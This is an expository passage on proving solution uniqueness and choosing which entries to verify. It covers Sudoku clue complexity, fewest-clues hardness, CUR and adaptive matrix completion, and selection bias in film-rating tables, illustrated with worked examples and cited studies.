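A second solution is a short proof that the first is not unique. In the search for a 16-clue Sudoku, the solver rejected each candidate by finding a second solution. Nobody knows of a comparably short kind of proof that shows uniqueness for every puzzle with only one solution.

The class *co-NP* consists of questions for which every "no" answer has a short proof. "Is this solution the only one?" is one of the hardest questions in the class. If every unique solution had a short proof of uniqueness, NP and co-NP would be the same class. Most researchers doubt that they are, but assuming that they differ is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

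Many individual puzzles do have short proofs that their clues suffice. When forced moves fill the whole grid, the list of those moves is such a proof, with at most one entry per cell. *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* notes that such puzzles are quick to complete and certify on grids of any size. If the forced moves run out before the grid is full, a solver has to try different values and follow each one to a contradiction. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the grid.

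Someone without a solution can decide whether exactly one exists by answering two questions in NP: whether there is a solution and, if so, whether there is another. The task is therefore only slightly harder than answering either question alone, but its exact difficulty is less clear. Nagao and Sekiguchi (2025), in *Meta Theorem for Hardness on FCP-Problem*, describe its classification as unresolved for one standard family of constraints.

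### Finding the fewest clues

In *The Fewest Clues Problem*, Demaine, Ma and colleagues (2016) ask whether adding at most k clues to a partly filled grid can leave exactly one solution. The answer is yes if the setter can choose a solution and clues so that every other way to fill the grid breaks a rule or contradicts a clue. Questions of this form, in which some choice must work against every alternative, make up the second level of the *polynomial hierarchy*, one level above NP. Demaine and colleagues prove that the question is complete for this level, meaning it is among the hardest there, for Sudoku, Latin squares and constraints on three statements.

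| Question about a large Sudoku | Difficulty | Short proof available |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a solution? | NP-complete | If yes: a solution |
| Given one, is there another? | NP-complete | If yes: another solution |
| Is there exactly one? | Two questions in NP | If there are several: two solutions |
| Can k more clues leave exactly one? | Complete for the second level | None known in general |

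The proof has to prevent the setter from using clues in unintended places. One version attaches four extra statements, t, f, t′ and f′, to each statement x whose value the setter is meant to choose:

- At least one of t and f is true.
- If f is true, x is false.
- At least one of t′ and f′ is true.
- If t′ is true, x is true.

The clues "f′ is false" and "t is false" each fix all five statements, the first making x true and the second making x false. If a group has no clue, several combinations always remain. With k groups and only k clues, the setter must use exactly one clue in each group, and so can only choose the k values. An obvious solution, like the all-false one above, is then unique exactly when the adversary has no successful reply.

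Finding the fewest clues is easier when there is a fast way to check that they leave only one solution. Such a method exists for constraints on two statements, such as "if A then B", so a set of clues is itself a short proof that it suffices. Demaine and colleagues show that finding the fewest clues is NP-complete in this case. When each constraint requires two statements to agree or disagree, the problem is easy, because the fewest clues needed equals the number of connected components, or groups of statements linked by constraints.

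Even roughly estimating the fewest clues needed can be hard. A construction that Cooper and Kirkpatrick use for critical sets shows why. Suppose we want to know whether three colours are enough to colour a network of n cells so that linked cells differ. We replace each link with 1,000n new cells, each linked to both of the cells that the old link joined. If those two cells have different colours, every new cell between them must take the third colour. If they have the same colour, every new cell could take either of the other two, so its colour must be given as a clue.

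If three colours are enough for the original network, the setter can choose such a colouring, and its n cells determine the whole solution. Otherwise, every solution needs at least 1,000n anchors. Telling these two cases apart therefore decides whether three colours are enough, which is an NP-complete problem.

Researchers have mostly proved such results one puzzle at a time. Nagao and Sekiguchi give conditions under which second-level completeness carries over from one problem P to another problem Q. A fast translation from P to Q must match their solutions one to one. Each symbol in a solution of Q must either be the same in every solution or depend on exactly one symbol in the matching solution of P, with different values of the symbol in P giving different values of the symbol in Q.

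Each clue in one puzzle then corresponds to one clue in the other, so both need the same number. If a symbol of Q depended on two symbols of P, one clue in Q could give as much information as two in P. The argument also requires every symbol of P to affect some symbol of Q, because otherwise a clue about that symbol would have no counterpart, but the theorem doesn't list this condition. Nagao and Sekiguchi apply the theorem to four pencil puzzles: Yosenabe, Choco Banana, Nondango and Double Choco. It is still unknown whether the fewest-clues version of every NP-complete problem is complete for the second level.

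These classes describe how difficulty grows with size, so they don't apply to a single 9 by 9 grid, but finding the fewest clues for one is still slow in practice. Tjusila and colleagues fixed the solution grid in advance and used a general-purpose optimizer. Given 1,000 difference sets, the optimizer found the minimum for 43 of 50 grids within the limit of four days per grid, typically in about 18 hours. Given 5,000, it solved only 29, because the longer list slowed every step.

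### Completing and certifying ordinary puzzles

Worst-case results concern the hardest instances, and ordinary ones can be much easier. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, argues that AI and other advances in computing already bring most of the benefits that P = NP would.

*Measuring Sudoku Difficulty* (Aled Williams, October 2026) compares the effort of finding a Sudoku solution with the effort of proving it unique. A solver first completes each puzzle. It then starts afresh with the solution supplied and has to show that no other grid fits the clues, a task Williams calls certification. The main collection has 32,000 puzzles with unique solutions, 500 for each number of clues from 17 to 80. Another 64 puzzles, with 21 to 26 clues each, come from a collection of very hard ones, and none of them can be started with a simple forced move.

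Williams used three methods:

- The *assignment model* has a yes/no unknown for every combination of cell and digit.
- The *natural model* has a number from 1 to 9 for every cell, and a yes/no unknown for each of the 810 pairs of cells that must differ, recording which is larger.
- CP-SAT, a constraint solver, works directly with the rule that the digits in each row, column and block all differ.

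A program called HiGHS handles the first two models. It begins by allowing fractional values, which gives an easier problem called a *linear relaxation*. Williams counts the steps HiGHS takes to solve these relaxations and, for CP-SAT, the number of branches in the search.

On the 32,000 puzzles, the assignment model and CP-SAT recorded zero steps and zero branches for both tasks, because simplification and direct deduction were enough. The natural model also recorded zero for 30,038 puzzles, including all those with more than 30 clues. Among the other 1,962, certification took more steps than completion for 1,573 and fewer for 389. Where both tasks took at least one step, certification typically took 1.64 times as many. Puzzles that were hard to complete also tended to be hard to certify, with a rank correlation of 0.84 (1 would mean that both tasks rank the puzzles' difficulty in the same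 order).

On the 64 harder puzzles, the relationship depended on the method:

| Method | Measure | Median, completion | Median, certification | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment model | Steps | 1,224 | 4,189 | 0.03 |
| Natural model | Steps | 42,147 | 79,260 | 0.40 |
| CP-SAT | Branches | 2,231 | 2,278 | 0.88 |

In the assignment model, the effort needed to complete a hard puzzle barely predicted the effort needed to certify it. For CP-SAT, the correlation is strong when effort is measured by counting branches, but it falls to 0.50 with the solver's own measure of total work.

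The natural model needs so many steps because its linear relaxation no longer enforces the rules of Sudoku. Once the yes/no unknowns can be fractions, the blank cells can hold any numbers between 1 and 9, even a 5 in every one. The assignment model's relaxation keeps much more information, and it has only one solution if simple forced moves complete the puzzle. Such moves complete 29,658 of the 32,000 puzzles, yet the natural model still needed steps to certify 1,096 of those.

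The effort can change even when the solution stays essentially the same. Renaming the digits of one puzzle changed the number of steps the natural model needed for certification from 0 to as many as 15,563. Adding a correct clue to another puzzle raised the number of steps needed to complete it from 5,690 to 55,415. Williams therefore treats difficulty as dependent on the formulation, the solver and the measure as well as the puzzle. All the puzzles are 9 by 9, so the measurements don't show how the effort for either task grows with grid size.

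### A ring of distances on a line

A fast randomized test can check whether a pattern of measurements is generically rigid, for sensor networks, or finitely completable, for matrices. It can still be hard to check whether a particular set of measurements suffices.

Suppose sensors on a line are linked in a ring, and we know the distance along each link. As we go round the ring, each link takes us left or right, and we must end where we started. Finding a layout therefore means splitting the distances into two groups with equal totals. Deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split this way is NP-complete.

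Deciding whether a known layout is unique is just as hard. Take links of length 3, 5 and 8, which total 16, and add two links of length 8, half the total. One layout goes right along the first three links and left along the added two. In any other layout, apart from its mirror image, the added links go in opposite directions and cancel, so the first three must split into two groups of equal total length. Because 3 + 5 = 8, such a split exists and the first layout is not unique. If the third length is 9 instead, the total is 17 and each added link is 8.5. No equal split exists, so the layout is unique.

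A ring on a line generically has just one layout, up to shifts and reflection, because a second equal split of the same distances would be a coincidence. The hard cases are built from such coincidences and need distances with many digits. If each distance is a whole number of at most three digits, a computer can quickly solve the problem by listing the positions reachable after each link.

### Known entries in the worst places

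Low-rank matrix completion also has hard cases, even when the matrix's information is perfectly evenly spread. Chawin and Haviv (2025), in *New Hardness Results for Low-Rank Matrix Completion*, prove this by turning colouring problems into matrices. Each cell of a network gets a row and a column. The diagonal entries are 1, the entry for two linked cells is 0, and all other entries are unknown. Here is the matrix for a ring of five cells, with the completion that comes from colouring them red, blue, red, blue, green:

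```
known          one completion

1 0 . . 0      1 0 1 0 0
0 1 0 . .      0 1 0 1 0
. 0 1 0 .      1 0 1 0 0
. . 0 1 0      0 1 0 1 0
0 . . 0 1      0 0 0 0 1
```

The completion has a 1 wherever two cells share a colour, and its rank is 3, the number of colours. Any colouring with d colours gives a positive semidefinite completion of rank d in the same way. If every colour occurs equally often, μ is 1, the smallest possible value.

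In the other direction, a positive semidefinite completion of rank d gives each cell d coordinates, and the coordinates of linked cells have inner product zero. Two linked cells therefore can't have the same pattern of positive, negative and zero coordinates, so using these patterns as colours gives a valid colouring with at most 3^d colours. This bound is too loose to carry over the known hardness results for colouring. Chawin and Haviv therefore transform the network so that the number of colours it needs falls to roughly its logarithm, and then prove a closer relation between colours and rank.

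Their theorem shows that matrix completion can be NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, even when small errors and extra rank are allowed. Suppose the known entries are at most 1 in size and have an exact positive semidefinite completion of rank d with μ = 1. For any fixed factor, such as 10, there is an error tolerance such that, for all sufficiently large d, it is NP-hard to find a positive semidefinite matrix of rank below 10d that fits the known entries within that tolerance.

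The recovery guarantees for random samples assume incoherence and random positions. Chawin and Haviv's result shows that, if P ≠ NP, incoherence alone doesn't ensure that a low-rank completion can be found efficiently. The result is about finding a completion, not checking that it is unique, and the known entries may allow many completions, as they do for the ring of five cells. The missing entries in a real table are unlikely to encode a colouring problem, so the table may still be easy to complete. But the guarantees apply only if its known entries are a random sample.

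## Choosing which entries to verify

In the hard cases from the previous section, the known entries are in unhelpful places, and random sampling picks many entries that add no information. Choosing the entries can avoid both problems. For a low-rank matrix, a well-chosen set of known entries can be no larger than the number of degrees of freedom and still determine the rest through a few linear equations.

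### Reading full rows and columns

Take an m by n matrix A of rank r, and read r of its columns and r of its rows in full. Let C be the chosen columns, R the chosen rows, and U the r by r block where they cross. If U is invertible,

A = C U⁻¹ R.

The r columns contain rm entries and the r rows contain rn, but adding these double-counts the r² entries where they cross, so the total is r(m + n − r).

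The formula works because every column of A is a combination of the chosen columns. Its entries in the chosen rows give r equations for the r coefficients, and these have exactly one solution when U is invertible. For example, suppose we have read the first two rows and columns of this matrix of rank 2:

```
1 2 3 3
1 3 4 5
2 5 . .
1 1 . .
```

If column 4 is x times column 1 plus y times column 2, the top two rows give x + 2y = 3 and x + 3y = 5. So x = −1 and y = 2, and the missing entries in column 4 are 8 and 1. Column 3 is the sum of the first two columns, so its missing entries are 7 and 2.

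The same design fails here:

```
1 2 1 3
1 2 2 4
2 4 . .
3 6 . .
```

Column 2 is twice column 1, so the crossing block is singular. Row 3 could be twice row 1, which ends in 2 and 6, or twice row 2, which ends in 4 and 8. *Perspectives on CUR Decompositions* (Hamm and Huang, 2019) proves that the block has rank r exactly when the chosen rows and the chosen columns each have rank r, so we can look for suitable rows and suitable columns separately.

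A block that is almost singular is also a problem because it magnifies small errors. If the 3 in the first example's crossing block were 2.01 and the 5 were 3.02, x and y would still be −1 and 2. But recording 3.02 as 3.03 would change them to −3 and 3, and the 8 would become 9. Lazzarino, Pearce and Pritchard (2026), in *Blind error estimation for CUR approximation*, recommend choosing the columns first and then using them to choose the rows. Reading more than r rows or columns also makes the result more robust, as de Hoog and Hegland (2025) note in *Determinant-Based Error Bounds for CUR Matrix Approximation*.

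In a generic matrix of rank r, any r rows and r columns determine the rest. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 5, that means 9,975 entries, compared with about 16,000 random ones for an even chance of success. Choosing entries saves much more when the information is unevenly spread. The earlier matrix with five blocks of ones needs more than 37,000 random entries for reliable recovery, but one row and one column from each block are enough. Five rows picked at random come from five different blocks only about 4% of the time, so someone who doesn't know the matrix has to find good rows and columns while sampling it.

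### Testing one column at a time

Suppose 999 columns of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix are multiples of one another and the remaining column is unrelated to them. The matrix has rank 2 whatever the odd column contains, so we must read all 1,000 of that column's entries to recover it. A random sample would need to cover about 999,300 of the million cells to have an even chance of including them all.

Krishnamurthy and Singh (2013), in *Low-Rank Matrix and Tensor Completion via Adaptive Sampling*, find such columns with a simple test:

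1. Pick some rows at random, and read the next column's entries in those rows.
2. Check whether these entries are a combination of the same entries in the columns already read in full.
3. If they aren't, read the whole column and pick new random rows for the columns that follow.
4. If they are, use the same combination to fill in the rest of the column.

With ten sampled rows, this usually reads two columns in full and ten entries from each of the others, for a total of 11,980 entries. *On the Power of Adaptivity in Matrix Completion and Approximation* (Krishnamurthy and Singh, 2014) proves that no plan fixed in advance can do nearly as well on every matrix of this kind. The odd column could be anywhere, so such a plan has to read a fixed share of all the entries.

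A column that is a combination of the earlier ones always passes the test. A column that isn't can pass by mistake if it differs from such a combination in only a few rows. If 999 columns consist entirely of ones and the last has a single 2 among its ones, ten sampled entries miss the 2 99% of the time. The method therefore still needs the rows' shares to be fairly even, but it drops the other half of the incoherence assumption, so the columns' shares can be as uneven as we like. As we saw at the start, a matrix with one nonzero entry requires many observations even with adaptive methods.

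The number of sampled entries needed per column depends on the rank r and μ, and doesn't grow with the size of the matrix. For rank 5, μ = 1 and a 1% chance of failure, the 2013 theorem requires about 4,000 entries per column, so it guarantees no saving for a matrix with 1,000 rows. The 2014 analysis of the same method reduces the growth with rank from r^1.5 log r to r log² r, but its constants make the number required for rank 5 about four times larger. *Noise-Tolerant Life-Long Matrix Completion via Adaptive Sampling* (Balcan and Zhang, 2016) reduces the growth to r log r, the rate suggested by Krishnamurthy and Singh's simulations.

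Balcan and Zhang also allow a few columns to be random junk. A junk column fails the test, so the method reads it in full, but a later column is unlikely to be a combination that includes it. At the end, the method discards every fully read column that isn't part of the combination for any other column. This works only if each independent direction in the true columns appears in at least two of them. The odd column above doesn't meet this condition, and it can't be distinguished from junk using the data.

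Ramazanli and Poczos (2020), in *Optimal Adaptive Matrix Completion*, build the crossing block of the row-and-column design one step at a time. They read a random entry from each column in turn and compare it with the value the formula predicts from the rows and columns already read. If the two differ, they read the entry's row and column in full, because adding them keeps the block invertible. They stop after r such steps.

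The total number of entries is r(m + n − r) plus the extra entries used in the search. The theorem limits these extra entries, with 99% probability, to about 23 for a generic 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of rank 5 and about 580 for the matrix with five blocks of ones. The limit is about 10,600 for the matrix with the odd column, because the search has to find that column.

This version needs to know the rank. If the rank is unknown, Ramazanli and Poczos stop the algorithm once every prediction has been correct for a chosen number of passes over the columns. If the matrix has a single nonzero entry, each pass has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it, so stopping after a few passes usually returns a matrix of zeros.

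### Sampling by leverage score

Another approach keeps random sampling but draws more entries from the rows and columns that carry the most information. The *leverage score* of a row is its share of the matrix's information divided by the average row's share, and μ is the largest score of any row or column. In *Completing Any Low-rank Matrix, Provably*, Chen, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2015) sample each cell with a probability proportional to the sum of its row's and column's scores, capped at 1. They prove that nuclear norm minimization then recovers any n by n matrix of rank r from on the order of nr log² n entries, without assuming incoherence. In a large enough matrix, the odd column's score is so high that every cell in it is sampled.

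The theorem assumes that we know the true scores, or good enough bounds on them, and these depend on the unknown matrix. Chen and colleagues propose estimating them in two stages:

1. Spend part of the budget on a uniform random sample, fill the other cells with zeros, and compute the scores of the closest matrix of rank r.
2. Spend the rest according to these estimated scores, and complete the matrix from all the entries read.

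In their simulations on 500 by 500 matrices of rank 5, the two-stage method needed about 31,000 of the 250,000 entries, almost as few as with the true scores, unless the matrices were very uneven. They did not prove how many entries the method needs in general. It can't work for every matrix, because if a matrix has only one nonzero entry and the first sample misses it, there is no way to tell where to look next.

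Chen and colleagues do prove a guarantee for a different two-stage method, which starts by reading some randomly chosen rows in full. If the rows' shares are fairly even, these rows very probably give the columns' scores exactly. The table compares the methods for an n by n matrix, leaving out constants.

| Method | Entries | Shares that must be fairly even |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sample | μnr log² n | rows and columns |
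| Krishnamurthy and Singh, 2013 | μnr^1.5 log r | rows |
| Krishnamurthy and Singh, 2014 | μnr log² r | rows |
| Balcan and Zhang | μnr log r | rows |
| Chen and colleagues, full rows first | μnr log² n | rows |
| Chen and colleagues, scores known | nr log² n | none |
| Ramazanli and Poczos, rank known | r(2n − r) plus the search | none, but the search may be long |

### Verifying a place where two solutions differ

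Sudoku has no formula like the one for matrices, but a solver can suggest what to check next:

1. Look for two different solutions that fit all the anchors.
2. If only one exists, stop.
3. Otherwise, verify a place where the two differ, add the answer to the anchors, and start again.

Whatever the answer is, it rules out at least one of the two solutions. The procedure also never checks a value that earlier anchors had already fixed. Tjusila and colleagues search for alternatives to a known grid, but here nobody knows the solution, so the solver has to supply both grids.

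Take the earlier 4 by 4 puzzle with three clues and three solutions:

```
clues        first        second       third

1 . . .      1 2 3 4      1 2 3 4      1 2 3 4
. . . 2      3 4 1 2      3 4 1 2      4 3 1 2
. . 4 .      2 1 4 3      2 3 4 1      2 1 4 3
. . . .      4 3 2 1      4 1 2 3      3 4 2 1
```

Suppose the first solution is the true one and the solver returns the first and second. They differ in columns 2 and 4 of the bottom two rows. We verify the cell in row 3, column 2, and find a 1, which rules out the second solution. The solver now returns the first and third, which differ in columns 1 and 2 of rows 2 and 4. We verify the cell in row 2, column 1, and find a 3, which leaves only the first solution after two checks. One check would have been enough if we had picked row 4, column 2, where each solution has a different digit.

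With agree/disagree constraints, even a careless choice of entries leads to the minimum number of checks, because two solutions can differ only in components that have no anchor, so every check fixes a new component. In other problems, a careless choice can require many more checks than necessary. For example, in a chain of 1,000 statements where each implies the next, every solution is a run of false statements followed by a run of true ones. If all the statements are false, someone who already knows this needs only one anchor, the last statement. But the solver might first return two solutions that differ only at statement 1, then two that differ only at statement 2, and so on, which would take 1,000 checks.

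### Splitting the remaining solutions evenly

In the chain, it is much better to check the middle statement first. Either answer leaves about half of the 1,001 possible solutions, so repeatedly checking the middle remaining statement finds the right one in at most ten checks. More generally, we can group the remaining solutions by the value they give each entry, then verify the entry whose groups are most equal in size.

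Counting answers also shows that someone who doesn't know the solution can need more entries to identify it than someone who does. Four checks in a 4 by 4 Sudoku have at most 4⁴ = 256 possible sets of answers, but there are 288 grids, so some grids take at least five checks to identify. By the same argument, an unknown 9 by 9 grid takes at least 23 checks in the worst case. A setter who knows the 9 by 9 grid, like the teacher in the definition of teaching dimension, never needs more than 21 clues.

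Choosing the most even split each time isn't always the best plan, but there is a limit to how much worse it can be on average. If all N solutions are equally likely at the start, the number of solutions a given check is expected to rule out never rises as other answers come in. This is an example of *adaptive submodularity*. It implies that always picking the check expected to rule out the most solutions takes, on average, at most a factor of order log N more checks than the best possible plan. For 9 by 9 Sudoku, log N is about 50, so the guarantee alone is weak.

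The larger difficulty is that finding an even split requires counting the remaining solutions, which is usually harder than finding two of them. A practical compromise is to have the solver generate a few dozen varied solutions and verify the place that divides them most evenly. In the chain, this would quickly narrow the range if the solver's solutions were well spread out.

### Prices, missed rivals and wrong constraints

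Some entries cost more to verify than others. *Matrix Completion with Heterogeneous Cost* (Ramazanli, 2022) considers costs that vary by column and costs that vary by entry. When the cost depends only on the column, the column-by-column test can take the columns in order of increasing cost. If the test makes no mistakes, the columns it reads in full are then the cheapest independent set. For puzzles, we can choose the check with the highest expected number of solutions ruled out per unit of cost, and a guarantee of the same kind holds for the average cost.

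A rule for choosing entries can waste the budget if it ignores the constraints on the solution. In *Matrix Completion*, Panish and Villani (2025) describe a toy rule that gives an entry a higher score when its row and column are mostly unread, then divides the score by the entry's price. In one of their examples, entries in a tenth of the rows cost 10 each and the rest cost about 0.5, so the rule would read nearly all the cheap entries before any expensive one. But a generic matrix of rank 5 needs five entries in every row, including the expensive rows, and most of the cheap entries would be redundant.

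Checking where two solutions differ requires a solver that can find a second solution. If the solver stops without an answer, a second solution may still exist, so we can safely stop checking only when the solver has proved that there is none. Proving this can be much harder than finding a second solution. Search times can also vary widely within one problem. When Tjusila and colleagues generated 250,000 minimal difference sets for 50 Sudoku grids, 94% of the sets took less than a minute each, but the slowest took nearly three hours. Their program had to find the sets in order of size, which is harder than finding any second solution.

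Wrong constraints can make us stop too early. If one statement in the chain of 1,000 breaks the pattern, the ten checks will probably miss it, and the solver will still report a unique solution. The row-and-column design has the same weakness, because its entries can't show that the true rank is higher. Constraints that are too loose do less harm because they only lead to unnecessary checks.

A strong assumption can save many checks if it is right. *Optimal Transfer Learning for Missing Not-at-Random Matrix Completion* (2025) takes the coordinates of the rows and columns from a related matrix and estimates only how they combine. At rank 5, this leaves 25 unknown numbers instead of 9,975. If the two matrices don't share these coordinates, reading more entries improves the estimate of the 25 numbers but can't correct the coordinates.

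Some of the budget should therefore go on testing the completed solution. Lazzarino and colleagues do this for X-ray experiments in which measuring a full matrix can take up to five days. After completing the matrix from r rows and r columns, they measure a few more columns at random and add up the squared errors. To estimate the total squared error, they multiply this sum by the ratio of columns not used in the completion to extra columns measured. The estimate is correct on average, but it can be badly wrong in a single case if the errors are concentrated in a few columns. For example, if a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix assumed to have rank 5 has errors in only one column, 20 extra columns will miss it 98% of the time, and the estimate will be zero. The other 2% of the time, the estimate will be about 50 times too large.

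## When the known entries are not a random sample

The methods in the previous section let someone choose which entries to verify. With film ratings, customers choose which films to rate, and their reasons affect how well we can predict the ratings they don't give.

### Three reasons for a missing rating

Suppose a website wants to complete a table of its customers' film ratings. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, apply three standard definitions to such tables:

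- Ratings are *missing completely at random* if the values in the table have no effect on which entries are known. This would be true if customers rated films drawn by lottery. The guarantees for uniform random samples assume this case.
- Ratings are *missing at random* if the chance that a rating is missing depends only on ratings the website already has. For example, the website might ask for more horror ratings from customers who gave their first horror film a high score.
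- Ratings are *missing not at random* if the missing values themselves affect what is missing, as when customers skip films they would dislike.

We can't always tell from the known ratings which case we are in. If nearly all of them are high, customers may like nearly everything, or they may not rate the films they dislike. Marlin and colleagues therefore collected a random sample in 2006, in which 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio each rated ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000. Ratings of four or five stars were many times rarer in this sample than among the songs these users had chosen to rate.

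This difference doesn't prove that the ratings were missing not at random, because the station also played more of what users had already rated highly. But about 65% of the users said their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. While 94% said they very often rated songs they loved and 78% said the same of songs they hated, only 37% said so of songs they felt neutral about.

### How the average goes wrong

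Suppose there are 10,000 possible ratings and people mostly rate films they like. In the table below, each star below four divides the chance that a rating is known by four. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) uses this pattern to imitate a real set of film ratings.

| Stars | All ratings | Chance of being known | Known ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,500 | 1% | 55 |
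| 2 | 2,300 | 4% | 92 |
| 3 | 1,400 | 16% | 224 |
| 4 | 600 | 64% | 384 |
| 5 | 200 | 64% | 128 |

The known ratings average 3.50 stars, but the true average is 1.77. A table a hundred times larger would give the same wrong average and make it look more precise.

Holding back some of the known ratings as a test doesn't reveal the problem, because the test ratings have the same bias. Schnabel and colleagues showed this with a complete table, built from real film ratings, in which they made 5% of the entries visible. They compared two sets of predictions. The first wrongly gave five stars to some one-star ratings, and the second wrongly gave five stars to the same number of four-star ratings. Across the whole table, the average error was 0.102 stars for the first set and 0.026 for the second. Measured on the visible ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse set appeared better.

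### Structural gaps and selection bias

Known entries that are not a random sample can cause two problems. A *structural gap* leaves some entries undetermined, so no method can recover them. *Selection bias* causes a method to estimate entries incorrectly even though the known entries contain enough information to complete the matrix.

Customers who have rated nothing leave a gap of this kind. Horror fans who rate only horror films and romance fans who rate only romances also leave one, because their ratings form two separate blocks, like the two known quarters in the earlier example.

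Chatterjee (2019), in *A deterministic theory of low rank matrix completion*, gives an exact condition for stable recovery of large matrices of bounded rank. Recovery is *stable* if two such matrices that nearly agree on the known entries must nearly agree everywhere. This is possible exactly when the share of known entries stays above zero in essentially every part of the matrix, however we reorder the rows and columns. The condition doesn't require random sampling, so a pattern that depends on the ratings can still meet it.

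The 10,000 ratings above have no gap of this kind if customers of every type sometimes rate films of every type. Selection bias still made the average wrong by 1.7 stars.

### When selection does no harm

Selection bias disappears if the matrix has exactly rank r, the known entries are free of error, and their positions allow only one rank-r completion. That completion is the true matrix, regardless of why those entries are known. For instance, if every rating in a table were 3, any set of known ratings would average 3.

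The pattern of known entries may even depend on their values. Each uniquely completable pattern fails for only a negligible set of matrices. There are only finitely many patterns for a given matrix size, so none of the uniquely completable ones fails for a generic matrix.

In *Matrix completion with data-dependent missingness probabilities*, Bhattacharya and Chatterjee (2021) confirmed this by simulation. They generated 100 by 100 matrices of rank 7 with values spread evenly between −1 and 1. Values near −1 or 1 had an 80% chance of being known, compared with 30% for values near zero. Nuclear norm minimization, constrained to keep all entries between −1 and 1, almost always recovered the whole matrix without being given these probabilities. Its mean squared error was about 0.000000001.

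If the rank is only approximate, no matrix of rank r fits every entry exactly, so any method leaves some error. It fits best where many entries are known. The simplest rank-one matrix has the same number everywhere. In the film example, the number that best fits the known ratings is 3.50, while the number that best fits all the ratings, known and unknown, is 1.77.

Noise can also mislead a method when it affects which entries are known, even if the true matrix has exactly low rank. Suppose every customer's settled opinion of every film is 3 stars, but mood shifts each rating to either 2 or 4, and customers post only the 4s. A matrix of all 4s has rank one and fits every known rating, so more ratings posted this way would never reveal the error. If customers instead choose which films to rate based on their settled opinions, the effects of mood average out across the known ratings.

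Bhattacharya and Chatterjee also tested a noisy case. Each entry had a true value between 0 and 1, which was both the chance that the entry was known and the chance that a known entry was recorded as 1 rather than 0. Nuclear norm minimization had a mean squared error of 0.112, worse than the 0.083 from guessing 0.5 for every entry. Much of this error came from reproducing every recorded 0 and 1 exactly. A method that smooths out noise and corrects for selection had an error of 0.017.

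### Weighting by the chance of being known

A one-star rating in the film example has a 1% chance of being known, so each known one should count as 100. *Inverse probability weighting* divides the number of known ratings in each row of the table by their chance of being known. This recovers the original counts of 5,500, 2,300, 1,400, 600 and 200, and therefore the correct average.

Schnabel and colleagues use the same weights to fit a low-rank matrix. Apart from a term that discourages large coordinates, they minimize

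Σ (prediction − rating)² / P,

where the sum runs over the known ratings and P is each one's chance of being known. A rating enters the sum with probability P and then counts 1/P times, so on average it counts once, just as it would in a complete table. The argument requires P to be above zero for every entry.

A website that decides at random which films to show knows these chances. Otherwise someone has to estimate them, and mistakes about small chances matter most. If we took the chance of knowing a one-star rating to be 2% instead of 1%, the weighted average would be 2.06 instead of 1.77. Even with the right chances, the 55 known one-star ratings stand for an estimated total of 5,500. Random variation of about seven in the 55 is normal, and it changes the estimated total by 700.

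Schnabel and colleagues tested the method on two datasets in which people had also rated randomly chosen items. For the first, from Yahoo's radio service, they fitted the model to over 300,000 ratings that 15,400 users had chosen to give, and tested it on ratings that 5,400 users gave to ten random songs each. For the second, they asked 290 online workers to find the coat they most wanted to buy in a shop with 300 coats. Each worker then rated 24 of the coats they had looked at and 16 chosen at random. The table gives the mean squared error on the random items.

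| | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| Songs | 1.891 | 0.989 |
| Coats | 1.202 | 1.093 |

The improvement for songs is large, but the weighted method used extra information. Schnabel and colleagues estimated the chances for songs partly from about 2,700 of the random ratings, which they left out of the test. For coats, they estimated the chances from facts about the workers and the coats, and the improvement was much smaller.

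The choice of fitting method can matter more than the weights. *Missing Not at Random in Matrix Completion* (Ma and Chen, 2019) reports an error of 1.000 on the coats from a different method without weights, and 0.999 with the paper's own weights, described below. Across the six methods tested on the coats, these weights clearly helped one, hurt two and barely changed the other three.

A *doubly robust* estimate combines weights, based on each rating's estimated chance of being observed, with a model that predicts the missing ratings. As *PUID* (2026) explains, it approaches the right answer as the data grow if either the chances or the predictions are correct. It can fail if both are wrong, for example because neither model includes something that affects both what people watch and what they like.

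### Learning from the gaps

We know which ratings are missing, so Ma and Chen estimate each rating's chance of being known from a table that records only whether each rating is known. They assume that these chances follow a simple pattern, such as groups of customers tending to rate the same kinds of film. They also assume that each rating becomes known independently of the others, and that no chance is close to zero.

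They prove that the estimates become accurate as the table grows, but the guarantee is weak for tables of ordinary size. Even if every entry in a 1,000 by 1,000 table had the same 5% chance of being known, their bound on the mean squared error of the estimated chances would be about 2, which is uninformative because that error can never exceed 1.

Bhattacharya and Chatterjee assume instead that an entry's chance depends only on its own value, through an unknown smooth function. Their method for noisy data has three steps:

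1. Put a zero in every unknown cell and compute a low-rank approximation. Its entries estimate each value multiplied by its chance of being known.
2. Do the same with the table that records which entries are known, to estimate the chances.
3. Divide the first result by the second.

On simulated 500 by 500 matrices of rank 4, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.060 with the standard version to 0.007. For a real table with about 35,000 film ratings, the estimated chance of a rating being known mostly rises with the rating but dips near the top. The estimate couldn't be confirmed because nobody knows the missing ratings.

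Which entries are missing can also reveal taste. A customer who has rated forty horror films probably likes horror, whatever the scores. In *Noisy Matrix Completion under Informative Missingness*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) fit one low-rank model to the ratings and another to the pattern of missing entries, and let the two share some of their coordinates. The other coordinates are separate because some qualities, such as a film's camera work, may affect only its rating, and others, such as its availability on a streaming service, may affect only whether people rate it. They argue that inverse weights are too unstable when few entries are known. Their joint model predicted missing entries more accurately than competing methods in simulations and on real data.

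### Entries with no chance of being known

Some entries have no chance of being known. A customer may refuse to watch horror films, or a question may be so hard that nobody can check the answer. Weighting can't help, because no known entry can represent the missing ones. In the film example, if one-star ratings never appeared, the correct weights for all the others would give an average of 2.71 instead of 1.77.

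Only an assumption about the matrix itself can fill such a gap. Suppose Cleo never watches horror films, and we know these ratings:

```
        drama 1   drama 2   horror
Ana        4         2         5
Ben        2         4         1
Cleo       3         3         .
```

If the matrix has rank 2, Cleo's row must be the average of Ana's and Ben's, because it is their average on the dramas, so Cleo would give the horror film a 3. This calculation uses the row-and-column formula from the previous section, which doesn't involve the probability that Cleo rates the film.

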